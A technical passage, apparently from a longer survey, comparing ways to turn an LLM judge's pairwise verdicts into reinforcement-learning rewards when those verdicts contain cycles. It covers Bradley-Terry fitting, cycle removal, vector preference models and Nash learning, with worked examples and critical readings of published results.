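A trainer can also make the judge's verdicts fit one ranking before using them as rewards. The trainer can either fit a Bradley-Terry score to each answer, which spreads any contradiction over all the comparisons, or delete verdicts until no cycle remains. If the cycles are real, either method produces a winner that the judge's preferences don't support, and the two methods can produce different winners.

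### Two places to fit the scores

Most trainers fit Bradley-Terry scores before reinforcement learning starts, by training a reward model on comparisons from many prompts. Others fit them during training, to the comparisons within one group of rollouts. Both choose the scores that maximize the same log-likelihood:

log-likelihood = Σ nᵢⱼ × P(i beats j) × log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), summed over all ordered pairs

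Here nᵢⱼ is the number of times the judge compared answers i and j, P(i beats j) is the share of those comparisons that i won, and σ is the logistic function. A within-group fit gives each rollout its own free score, while a reward model uses a neural network to compute the score from the text of the prompt and the answer.

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) compares the data behind a public leaderboard with the data used to train reward models. The leaderboard fitted scores to 130 language models using more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In a typical reward-model dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers supply N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. The reward network makes up for the shortage by giving similar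 scores to answers with similar features.

Such a dataset can't show a cycle on any single prompt because it never contains all three comparisons among A, B and C. If accurate answers tend to beat brief ones, brief ones beat clear ones, and clear ones beat accurate ones, the contradiction is spread across thousands of prompts and looks like ordinary disagreement.

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, so the Bradley-Terry formula isn't essential. They propose a classifier that takes one answer and predicts whether it won its comparison. With enough data, this prediction is the answer's win rate against the answers it was compared with in the dataset. Their guarantees assume that a true order exists, so they don't cover cyclic preferences.

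### Fitting the running example

Whatever the counts, the best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its observed number:

Σⱼ nᵢⱼ σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ P(i beats j)

With equal counts, this gives the win-rate order, as before. The running example's scores are about 0.275 for A, 0.137 for C and −0.413 for B. They imply that A beats C 53% of the time, but the actual rate is 30%, and this error can't be detected from the scores alone.

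In this example, where every pair of rollouts in the group is compared, fitting scores hardly changes the advantages. Under GRPO, both the win rates and the fitted scores give A an advantage of +0.93, B −1.39 and C +0.46. Fitting becomes useful when some pairs are missing, because it accounts for the strength of each rollout's opponents.

The fit can also fail when the judge is consistent. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) notes that the score of an answer that wins all its comparisons goes to infinity. The scores are finite only if, for every way of splitting the answers into two sets, some answer in each set beats one in the other. With a single verdict per pair, this requires cycles that link all the answers. A small penalty on large scores keeps them finite and, with a complete round robin, doesn't change the order.

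The two kinds of fit differ more when the policy changes. A trained reward model gives A the highest score however the policy changes, so training moves the policy towards A. A within-group fit depends on the win rates in the group, so it doesn't push the policy in any direction when the rollouts are in the Nash proportions.

### When some pairs are missing

The equal counts matter. If the judge never compares one of the three pairs, the scores can reproduce the other two exactly, and the missing pair determines the winner:

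| Pair never compared | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1.60 | −0.60 | −1.00 | A, B, C |
| A and B | −0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 | B, C, A |
| B and C | 0.45 | −1.75 | 1.30 | C, A, B |

A much smaller imbalance can also change the order. If the judge compares C with A 25% more often than each of the other pairs, A and C get the same score, and above 25% C ranks first. For a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model, all these designs would give the same scores on average, and missing pairs would only add noise.

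*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) warns of the same problem in general. When win-or-lose data contain cycles but the fitted model does not allow them, a well-designed set of comparisons no longer guarantees that the scores isolate the transitive part of the preferences.

*OpenDeepThink* (2026), which selects and revises candidate solutions without training the policy, compares each candidate with four random others and fits scores to the results. Every candidate gets the same number of comparisons but meets different opponents, so the fitted scores may not match the win-rate order when preferences are cyclic. These distortions vary from step to step if the trainer draws new pairs for every group, but they are permanent in a reward model's dataset, and developers seldom choose the pairs with cycles in mind.

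Duplicates affect the fit even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a company can improve its chance of topping a leaderboard by submitting copies of one model, because each copy is scored on its own random votes and only one has to come first. GRPO is less vulnerable because it trains on every copy in the group, so copies scored too low offset those scored too high. A method that keeps only the top rollout would have the same weakness as the leaderboard.

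### Weighting verdicts by their strength

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a within-group fit to train models that repair software. The repository's tests decide whether each attempt passes. If all the attempts fail, they get the same reward, so GRPO has no training signal. To distinguish between failed attempts, the policy compares them in pairs, using a correct repair as a reference, and picks the one that made more progress. It also rates each preference as slight, clear or strong, and these ratings become weights of 1, 2 or 3 in a Bradley-Terry fit that penalizes large scores.

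The trainer then standardizes the scores, sets to zero any within half a standard deviation of the mean, and rescales the rest to lie between −0.15 and +0.15. This bonus is too small to give a failed attempt a higher reward than a successful one.

Weighting by strength has the same effect as changing how often the judge compares each pair. Suppose the judge strongly prefers A to B, clearly prefers C to A and slightly prefers B to C. With equal weights, all three answers would tie. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 and no penalty, the scores are about 0.60 for C, 0.20 for A and −0.80 for B. After the remaining steps, C gets +0.15, A gets 0 and B gets −0.15. The balanced fit to the judge's probabilities put A first, so how the trainer records preference strength can also decide the winner.

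After 400 training steps, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the method solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, compared with 32.1% when trained on test results alone. After 270 steps, a larger model reached 35.5% with the method and 34.4% without it. Random bonuses of the same size didn't reproduce the gains, so the comparisons evidently contained useful information. But these experiments don't show whether the Bradley-Terry fit worked better than simple win rates would have, and the reported spread comes from repeated evaluations rather than repeated training runs.

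### Deleting the weakest verdicts

Cycle removal treats the judge's verdicts as a directed graph:

1. Each rollout is a point, and each verdict is an arrow from the winner to the loser.
2. Each arrow gets a weight, such as the margin of victory or the number of votes.
3. The trainer deletes the arrows with the smallest total weight that break every cycle.
4. The remaining arrows determine the rewards.

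The deleted arrows form a minimum feedback arc set. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) uses the size of this set to measure how inconsistent a judge is. When language models compared names, the two least consistent wordings of the question required deleting about 28% of the arrows.

In the running example, the arrow from A to B has a margin of 0.8, the one from C to A 0.4, and the one from B to C 0.2. Deleting B's win over C breaks the cycle and leaves the order C, A, B, which is also Kemeny's ranking. If the reward is each answer's remaining wins minus its remaining losses, C gets 1, A gets 0 and B gets −1:

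| Reward | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | +0.93 | −1.39 | +0.46 |
| Balanced Bradley-Terry fit | +0.93 | −1.39 | +0.46 |
| Weakest verdict deleted | 0 | −1.22 | +1.22 |

If a group has no cycle, cycle removal deletes nothing, and wins minus losses give the same advantages as the win rate, as long as ties count as half a win. Cycle removal can therefore affect training only through groups that contain cycles.

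### Approximate methods

Finding the lightest set of arrows to delete is hard for large graphs, so developers use fast approximations. In Topological Consensus Rewards, Liu and colleagues first put the rollouts in order. They place any rollout with no losses in the next open place from the front and any with no wins in the next open place from the back. If neither kind exists, they put the rollout with the most wins minus losses in the next open place from the front. They repeat this with the remaining rollouts, then delete every arrow that points against the order.

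This method ignores the margins. In a cycle of three, the answers have equal records, so the program's tie-break determines which answer gets the advantage of +1.22. A random tie-break only adds noise, but a fixed rule could favor answers in particular positions in the group.

Adding margins to the same method doesn't necessarily help. In the running example, A has the highest total margin, 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so A would go first, followed by B and C. The method would then delete C's 0.4-margin win over A and keep B's weaker win over C.

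*RRC* (Wang et al.) uses a different approximation. The judge votes several times on each pair, and the trainer accepts results from most to least lopsided, skipping any that contradicts the order so far. Suppose rollout A beats B by 7 votes to 1, C beats A by 6 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 3. The trainer accepts A over B, then C over A. These put C ahead of B, so the trainer ignores B's win over C. Each rollout's reward is 0.1 times the number of rollouts ranked below it, so C gets 0.2, A gets 0.1 and B gets 0.

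This finds the right order for any cycle of three with unequal margins, but it can fail in larger groups. Suppose X beats Y by six votes, Y beats P and Q by four each, and P and Q each beat X by four. Keeping the six-vote win means overruling two four-vote wins, a total of eight votes, when overruling the six-vote win alone would remove both cycles.

With typical group sizes, the trainer doesn't need an approximation. Eight rollouts have only 40,320 possible orders, and a computer can check them all in far less time than the judge takes to make one comparison.

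### What cycle removal adds to training

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 1,000 user requests, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, and repeated each run five times. They trained the smaller model with GSPO, a variant of GRPO. GPT-4.1 graded Arena-Hard and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded WritingBench, so the training judge didn't grade the policies it had helped train. The Elo baseline raises or lowers ratings after each result, as in chess.

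| Reward | Arena-Hard, 14B | WritingBench, 14B | Arena-Hard, 8B | WritingBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 49.1 | 7.95 | 49.2 | 7.65 |
| Absolute scores | 48.4 | 8.12 | 50.2 | 7.86 |
| Judge ranks the whole group | 49.4 | 8.24 | 50.8 | 8.11 |
| Win rate | 51.6 | 8.44 | 51.9 | 8.39 |
| Elo ratings | 52.0 | 8.32 | 50.9 | 8.19 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 | 8.56 | 52.5 | 8.37 |

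Most of the improvement over absolute scores comes from using pairwise win rates. Removing cycles added 1.3 points on Arena-Hard for the larger model and 0.6 for the smaller one. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of about one point, a difference of 1.3 or more would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

A second experiment compared more ways of combining the same judge's verdicts, again with the 14B model on Arena-Hard:

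| Method | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 51.6 | 1.0 |
| Delete random arrows from cycles | 51.6 | 0.9 |
| Reverse random arrows in cycles | 51.0 | 1.0 |
| Bradley-Terry fit | 51.5 | 1.5 |
| Rank Centrality | 49.9 | 0.8 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 | 1.0 |
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 | 1.1 |

HodgeRank is the most informative baseline. It looks for scores whose differences come as close as possible to +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, measured by squared error. When the judge compares every pair, the solution is simply

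score of i = (wins of i − losses of i) / G

Under GRPO, this produces exactly the same advantages as a win rate that counts ties as half a win. HodgeRank deletes no verdicts, yet it scored 0.9 points above the win-rate baseline and only 0.4 below Topological Consensus Rewards. The 0.9-point difference must come from chance or from a different treatment of ties. Either may also explain most of the apparent benefit of removing cycles.

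The Bradley-Terry fit did no better than the win rate, as expected when the judge compares every pair. Rank Centrality should use a random walk that moves from losers to winners, so that it spends the most time at the best answers. The walk in the published pseudocode moves in the opposite direction, which would reward the worst answers, so Rank Centrality's low score is hard to interpret.

Liu and colleagues also varied the judge's instructions. Topological Consensus Rewards beat the win rate with all four versions:

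| Share of prompts with a cycle | Win rate | Topological Consensus Rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 51.6 | 52.4 | 0.8 |
| 5.7% | 50.2 | 51.4 | 1.2 |
| 6.3% | 51.2 | 52.9 | 1.7 |
| 6.7% | 50.6 | 51.8 | 1.2 |

The consistent lead suggests a small real advantage, and the lead was smallest where cycles were rarest. But a gain of 0.8 points is surprisingly large if only 2.3% of groups contain a cycle. Those instructions also produced the most ties, which again suggests that the treatment of ties may explain the gain. The cycle rates come from benchmark answers, though, and the policy's own rollouts may contain more cycles.

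For *RRC*, Wang and colleagues report that repairing cycles added 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger one. With the larger judge, however, eight votes and the repair together raised the score by only 1.3 points, from 38.7 to 40.0. If the repair alone added 1.9 points, the extra votes must have lowered the score by 0.6, which is implausible. Random variation between training runs is a better explanation. The repair takes almost no time, while the eight votes extended training from 13.2 to 15.2 hours.

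Deleting verdicts to remove cycles can discard correct ones, even if every cycle is an error. In Liu and colleagues' simulations with groups of eight, 76.3% of the deleted verdicts were wrong, so almost a quarter were correct. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) first pools the verdicts of several weaker judges, which should leave fewer errors to delete. Its proof that this recovers the true order also assumes that a true order exists and that each judge's verdicts are random distortions of it.

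### Judges that score one answer at a time

A reward model trained on comparisons can score each answer on its own during policy training. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) do this in *IRPM*, a method first released as IRPO, with a language model that critiques a single answer in writing and then scores it. The model samples its critiques, so the same answer can get different scores.

To train it, they take pairs of answers for which people have stated a preference. The model writes G critiques of the preferred answer, with scores c₁ to c_G, and G critiques of the rejected one, with scores r₁ to r_G. The Bradley-Terry probability becomes an average over all combinations:

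P(preferred answer wins) ≈ (1/G²) Σᵢ Σⱼ σ(cᵢ − rⱼ)

Using this probability directly as the reward made training collapse. The model could always increase its reward by pushing the scores further apart, even when their order was already right, and GRPO's normalization amplified the effect. The version that worked best gives a critique a reward of +1 if its score is on the correct side of the other answer's average score by at least a set margin, and −1 otherwise. The margin is larger for pairs where people expressed a stronger preference.

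When trained on the same data, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 77.1% accuracy on two benchmarks of answer pairs, compared with 77.7% for a pairwise judge and 71.6% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. The pairwise judge was better on RM-Bench and worse on JudgeBench. A model that writes a critique first therefore seems able to achieve most of the accuracy of pairwise judging without comparing answers.

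During policy training, IRPM needs eight scores for a group of eight rollouts. Song and colleagues contrast this with RRM, a pairwise judge that compares each rollout with four others, for 32 comparisons. A round robin would need only 28, and comparing each rollout with one greedy anchor would need eight, so IRPM saves calls only over schemes that use several opponents per rollout. Compared with RM-R1, another pairwise judge, IRPM cut the judging time per training step from 560 to 210 seconds. Training the judge took 22 hours longer, but policy training took 61 hours less.

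Training with this judge also raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 47.9% to 54.0%, and to 56.6% when the judge averaged four scores per answer. The 56.6% was higher than the accuracy reached with RM-R1 using similar compute for judging. Since a program can check MMLU-Pro answers, the model couldn't raise its accuracy merely by pleasing the judge.

A model that scores answers one at a time can't represent a cycle, but the human preferences behind it may contain one. Song and colleagues improved accuracy by 2.2 points by leaving out pairs with only a slight preference. If people slightly prefer B to C but have clear preferences on the other two pairs, this filter removes the same comparison as cycle removal does, and C gets the highest score.

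### When a single score is enough

If the judge's cycles are random errors around a true order, a single score is the right model. A balanced fit or a plain win rate will then usually be enough, and the training results give little reason to also delete verdicts. A pointwise model such as IRPM is attractive in this case because it avoids most of the comparisons.

If the cycle is real, more data makes the scores more precise but doesn't correct them. In the running example, a reward model trained on balanced comparisons always favors A, although C usually beats A. Deleting the weakest verdict favors C at first, but the policy doesn't settle on C. Once nearly all the rollouts are C, a group that also contains a B usually has no cycle to delete, so B gets the highest reward.

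A trainer can check whether one score per answer is enough by fitting scores to some pairs and using them to predict the others. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) measures intransitivity as the difference between the true log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model's prediction. In the running example, scores fitted to the other two pairs predict that A beats C 93% of the time instead of 30%, a difference of 3.45 in log-odds. If such differences remain large as the judge repeats its comparisons, one score per answer can't describe the judge's preferences. If the predicted winner also differs from the answer the judge usually prefers, as it does here, no ranking can describe them either.

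## Reward models that can represent cycles

A reward model can represent a cycle if it gives each answer a vector instead of a single score. A formula turns any two vectors into a preference score whose sign flips when the answers swap places. Such a model can reproduce all three of the judge's preferences in the running example. But the trainer still has to choose the opponents, and there is little evidence so far that the published gains come from modelling cycles.

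### From scores to vectors

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, introduced the General Preference Model. In its simplest form, a language model reads the prompt and answer i and returns two numbers, xᵢ and yᵢ. The preference score of i over j is

s(i, j) = xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ

and P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−s(i, j)), so s is the log-odds that i wins. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of s, which rules out position bias. If y is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes xᵢ − xⱼ, the Bradley-Terry model.

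If each answer is an arrow from the origin, i beats j when j's arrow lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from i's. Three arrows 120 degrees apart therefore form a cycle. With arrows of different lengths, the model can reproduce the running example exactly:

| Answer | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 2.197 |
| **C** | −0.185 | −0.847 |

The score of A over B is 1 × 2.197 − 0 × 0 = 2.197, which gives a probability of 0.9. The score of B over C is 0.406, which gives a probability of 0.6, and the score of C over A is 0.847, which gives 0.7.

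The full model gives each answer several such pairs of numbers and adds up their scores, with a weight for each pair that depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that n pairs per answer are enough to represent any preference scores among n answers, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network can learn the right vectors from text. They also scale every vector to length 1 to keep training stable. With this scaling, a model that uses one pair per answer can still get all three directions in the running example right, but not the exact probabilities.

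The language model processes each answer once, and the comparisons afterwards are simple arithmetic, so the compute grows with the number of answers instead of the number of pairs. The drawback is that the model never processes two answers together, so it can't check one against the other.

### A cycle still needs an opponent

Because the vectors reproduce the judge's preferences, a rollout's reward still depends on the anchor. To get one reward per rollout, the trainer has to choose an opponent or a mixture of opponents.

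A natural choice is the average score against the whole group. Since the formula is linear in each vector, this average equals the score against the group's average vector. In a group with one copy of each answer, A gets the highest reward and B the lowest, as with average win rates.

This reward changes with the policy, unlike a fixed Bradley-Terry score. If the vectors average to zero, every answer gets the same reward. In the running example, this happens when the policy outputs A 11.8% of the time, B 24.6% and C 63.7%.

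The Nash policy has slightly different weights, 14.3%, 28.6% and 57.1%, because it balances win probabilities instead of log-odds. An opponent who always gives B would beat the log-odds mixture 51.7% of the time. The trainer can avoid this by converting the scores into probabilities before averaging them.

### Tests on cycles and ordinary pairs

To test whether the model can learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues built four artificial datasets from UltraFeedback, which rates answers on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Each dataset arranges three of these qualities in a cycle. A small Gemma model using vectors correctly predicted 100% of the preferences in every dataset. When it used Bradley-Terry scores instead, its accuracy was 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

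A ranking can satisfy only two of the three preferences in a cycle, so if the test covers all three equally, the highest possible accuracy for a Bradley-Terry model is 66.7%. Zhang and colleagues liken the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, but three of the four are close to this maximum. The experiment confirms that the vector model can learn a cycle, but the cycles were built into the data.

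They also trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench:

| Numbers per answer | Gemma, 2B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bradley-Terry) | 74.85 | 90.56 |
| 2 | 80.33 | 91.37 |
| 4 | 80.43 | 91.60 |
| 6 | 82.29 | 91.86 |
| 8 | 81.00 | 91.90 |

The gain is large for the small model and modest for the larger one. But RewardBench only tests whether a model prefers the better of two answers, so a model that gives each answer a single score could get every question right. Vectors might still help indirectly if the training pairs contain conflicting criteria that a single score has to average.

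Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama policy with two self-play methods and two sizes of reward model. After three iterations, using vector reward models instead of Bradley-Terry models raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.7 to 4.1 points across the four comparisons. But the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the grader's bias toward long answers, fell by 1.4 to 4.5 points. The answers had become 17 to 65% longer, so the higher win rates are weak evidence of better writing.

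### One advantage per dimension

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use the General Preference Model with GRPO but keep its dimensions separate for longer. A dimension here means one pair of numbers. Their method, GPRL, works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight rollouts, and a frozen preference model gives each one three pairs of numbers.
2. For each dimension, the trainer calculates the scores between all the rollouts, which produces three 8 × 8 matrices.
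3. The trainer averages each rollout's scores against the others, separately in each matrix.
4. Within each dimension, the trainer subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation.
5. The rollout's advantage is the weighted sum of its three normalised scores.

The division in step 4 prevents a dimension with widely spread scores, such as one that tracks length, from dominating the update. But when a cycle leaves the rollouts with nearly equal scores, the division also magnifies the small differences between them.

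The method also monitors whether the policy is exploiting one dimension. It calculates each dimension's share of the total variance in the scores and uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far these shares have drifted from their starting values. If the drift exceeds 0.2, a controller lowers the weights of dimensions whose shares have grown, raises the others, and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the reference model. For example, if three equal shares become 80%, 10% and 10%, the drift is 0.46, and one correction changes the weights from 1, 1 and 1 to 0.45, 1.27 and 1.27.

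Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three passes through the data. The two 8B reward models, one with vectors and one with Bradley-Terry scores, learned from the same preference pairs:

| Measure | GRPO, Bradley-Terry | GPRL |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 41.92 | 56.51 |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 40.51 | 48.33 |
| Average answer length | 1,893 | 1,600 |
| MT-Bench | 7.69 | 8.33 |
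| WildBench | 35.41 | 37.98 |

This is a large improvement, and unlike in the self-play runs, the answers got shorter. On Arena-Hard v2, each policy won less than 2% of comparisons, too few to tell them apart.

After three passes, the length-controlled win rate was 52.84 without the controller, 3.67 points lower than with it. But the drift in the run without the controller ended at 0.11, well below the threshold of 0.2. Unless the drift had been much higher earlier, the controller would have had almost nothing to correct, and the difference would be chance. After two passes, the run without the controller was ahead by almost two points. The evidence that the controller helps is better for longer training. After five passes, the drift without the controller had reached 0.27, and the run with the controller led by 8.65 points.

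### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, show that the General Preference Model cannot always represent an answer that beats every answer in a cycle. Suppose a fourth answer, D, beats A, B and C. With one pair of numbers per answer, D's arrow can beat only arrows in the half-turn ahead of it, but the arrows in a cycle are spread too widely around the origin to all fit in that half-turn. A second pair of numbers solves this example, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, the same problem arises with some cyclic patterns.

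Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, HRC, therefore adds an ordinary score r to the vector formula:

s(i, j) = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + cyclic part of (i, j)

D can now beat the others by having a high enough r. The model still needs only one pass per answer.

Huang and colleagues base this on a theorem about splitting preferences into two parts. The transitive part comes from each answer's average score against a reference distribution of answers. The cyclic part is whatever remains, and it averages to zero for every answer. If A, B and C are equally common, the running example splits like this:

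| Comparison | Judge's log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| B over C | 0.41 | −0.74 | 1.15 |
| C over A | 0.85 | −0.30 | 1.15 |

The transitive part ranks the answers A, C, B, and the cyclic part pushes equally hard all the way around.

The split is unique only for a given reference distribution. If the answers instead appear 11.8%, 24.6% and 63.7% of the time, every average is zero and the whole preference counts as cyclic. So the trainer's choice of opponents also determines how much of the preference looks like a ranking.

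HRC doesn't strictly enforce the split either. Its vectors must average to zero to keep ranking out of the cyclic part, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may therefore have absorbed some of the ranking.

In a synthetic test with three answers in a cycle and a fourth that beat all three, HRC learned faster and was more accurate than the General Preference Model with four numbers per answer. With only two numbers per answer, the General Preference Model failed to learn the cycle, as the geometry predicts.

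The differences were small on RewardBench 2:

| Reward model | Gemma, 2B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General Preference Model, 2 numbers | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| General Preference Model, 4 numbers | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| HRC, 2 numbers and a score | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| HRC, 4 numbers and a score | 57.12 | 70.67 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise HRC's lead on questions with several equally correct answers, where the larger HRC model scored 74.51% and Bradley-Terry 73.53%. These percentages match 76 and 75 correct out of 102, a difference of one question. Removing individual design features from HRC changed its overall average by between −1.14 and +0.58 points, about as much as its lead over the other models.

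The schedule for policy training gives the transitive part a weight of 1 + 1/√t at iteration t and the cyclic part a weight of 1 − 1/√t. With the small reward model, this schedule reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2, 1.75 points higher than HRC with constant weights. On Arena-Hard, it reached 46.8%, compared with 42.1% for the General Preference Model and 40.9% for Bradley-Terry. With the larger reward model, however, constant weights did better on MT-Bench after two iterations, scoring 8.42 compared with 8.14.

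### Several rankings instead of vectors

A model can also represent a cycle as a mixture of consistent rankings. Chawla and colleagues fitted such a mixture to the language-model choices that had failed their test for a single ranking:

P(i beats j) = Σ π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)], summed over all rankings k

The judge uses ranking k in a share π_k of comparisons. In those comparisons, it picks at random with probability α_k and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry scores θ.

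They divided the pairs of items into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. In most combinations of model and task, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted the held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ranking, with or without the random choices. The mixture helped most with moral dilemmas and isotope half-lives. Because the test used held-out pairs, the gain can't come merely from the mixture's additional parameters fitting noise in the training data.

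The number of rankings varied widely. Gemma 4 31B needed one for the moral dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about 4.9. The second figure is uncertain because the method became less reliable at five rankings in tests on synthetic data. In 8 of the 28 combinations, the fit used only one ranking, although the earlier test had found inconsistencies in nearly all of them. A mixture therefore doesn't explain every departure from a single ranking.

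The rankings in a mixture can reflect either different values or confusion about facts. In people's moral choices, one ranking with a weight of 59% favored protecting children and pregnant women, and another with 26% favored protecting people of high status. But DeepSeek-R1 also had several rankings of US cities by population. Two of them, with a combined weight of 41%, placed Denver third, while the main one placed it 41st and its true rank is 19th. A trainer might want to preserve a disagreement about values but not a confusion about facts, and can't tell them apart from the mixture alone.

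A mixture is also less flexible than vectors. It can't reproduce the running example, because the three probabilities around the cycle add up to more than 2. Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture only with single rankings, so its better predictions don't show whether it would also beat the General Preference Model.

### What theory guarantees

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a more general formula. Each answer has a known list of d features, φ, and

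P(i beats j) = μ(φᵢᵀ Θ φⱼ)

where μ can be the logistic function and Θ is an unknown matrix that changes sign when transposed. An entry of Θ could describe, for example, how much an accurate answer gains against a brief one. The rank of Θ limits how complex the preferences can be, much as the number of pairs does in the General Preference Model.

The learner estimates Θ from verdicts and calculates the Nash policy for the estimate, with a penalty on both players for leaving a reference model. Lee and colleagues bound how far this policy falls short against its best opponent, counting the penalties. With a logistic μ and the usual Kullback-Leibler penalty of weight 1/η, the bound is

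shortfall ≤ (η/8 + 1/4) × ε²

where ε is the typical error in Θ along the features of the policy's answers. Halving the error therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. If ε is 0.1 and the penalty has weight 1, the shortfall is at most 0.004. With a weight of 0.01, the formula gives 0.13, and a second bound that grows roughly in proportion to ε is tighter, at 0.026. The quadratic bound thus helps most when the penalty is strong or the estimate is already accurate.

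If the features vary enough in every direction, the total shortfall over T rounds grows only with the square of log T, but this guarantee contains a factor of d⁴, which is about 3 × 10¹⁴ for d = 4,096 features. A second algorithm, which explores first and then commits to one policy, has a guarantee that depends on the rank instead of d⁴, but its total shortfall grows with the square root of T. Both results assume that the features are known and the formula is correct, whereas a reward model has to learn its features from data.

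### Cycles or extra capacity?

Umer and colleagues varied the number of dimensions in GPRL, which helps separate the two explanations. With the larger reward model, the length-controlled win rate was 44.21 with one dimension, 51.86 with two, 56.51 with three and 55.74 with six. They describe the one-dimensional version as a Bradley-Terry-style reward, but a single pair of numbers can represent a cycle unless one of them stays constant.

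The first dimension therefore lets the model represent cycles, but it raised the win rate only 2.3 points above the Bradley-Terry run's 41.92. The next two dimensions added another 12.3 points. Extra dimensions can represent more complicated cycles, but they can also separate qualities such as accuracy and length even when there are no cycles. Normalising all the dimensions together lowered the win rate to 52.34 and lengthened the average answer from 1,600 to 2,104 tokens, so part of the gain comes from how GPRL combines the dimensions.

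The schedule that Huang and colleagues used supports the same conclusion. It ignores the cyclic part in the first iteration and gives it about a quarter of the transitive part's weight in the third and final one. Their best results with the small reward model thus came from a reward that mostly followed the ranking.

None of these experiments includes the most useful baseline, a model that gives each answer three ordinary scores, which the trainer normalises separately and then adds. Such a reward can't represent a cycle within a group. GDPO combines scores in this way, and in the research-report experiment described earlier it did as well as win rates from a pairwise judge. If GDPO also matched GPRL, extra capacity and normalisation would explain GPRL's gain.

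A more direct test would use triples of rollouts for which repeated verdicts have confirmed a cycle. The trainer would hold out one pair from each triple and check whether the vector model predicts its winner better than the three-score model does. If it does, vectors can estimate every pair in a group with little compute. Otherwise, the trainer could use the simpler three-score model.

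## Training towards a policy that no opponent beats

To approach the Nash policy, the trainer repeatedly compares the model's answers with an opponent's and updates the model. The obvious opponent is the model itself, but if the judge's preferences are cyclic, a model that trains against itself can go around the cycle forever. Most research on this goal is about how to prevent that.

### The game and its penalty

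Munos and colleagues call the approach Nash learning from human feedback. It uses the game in which two policies each submit an answer and the judge picks one, but both players also pay a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model from which training starts:

value(π, π′) = P(π beats π′) − τ × KL(π, ref) + τ × KL(π′, ref)

Policy π tries to raise this value and policy π′ tries to lower it. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy, and τ is the weight of the penalty. One reason for the penalty is that a learned judge is more reliable on answers like those it has seen. It also guarantees that the game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

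π(y) proportional to ref(y) × e^(P(y beats π)/τ)

In the running example, with a reference policy that gives A, B and C equally often, the equilibrium depends on τ as follows:

| Penalty weight τ | A | B | C | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.1% | 30.1% | 34.8% | 0.051 |
| 0.1 | 28.1% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 0.036 |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 26.7% | 57.9% | 0.004 |
| 0 (Nash policy) | 14.3% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 0 |

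The equilibrium with the penalty, called the regularized equilibrium, is therefore a different target from the Nash policy, and many convergence proofs cover only the regularized one. An opponent who always gives answer y beats the regularized equilibrium with probability at most 1/2 + τ × log(1/ref(y)). If the reference model gives three answers with equal probability and τ = 0.01, the second term is only 0.011. But the reference model might give a particular answer of a few hundred words with probability e^−200. The second term is then 2, and the bound is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Reaching the regularized equilibrium therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that a language model is hard to beat.

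### Why self-play circles

Without a penalty, self-play makes an answer more probable when it wins more than half of its comparisons with the current policy. If the steps are very small, the probability a of answer A follows the replicator equation, which also describes competing species in evolutionary biology:

rate of change of a = a × (P(A beats the policy) − 1/2)

For the three answers in the running example, the rates are:

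- A: a × (0.4b − 0.2c)
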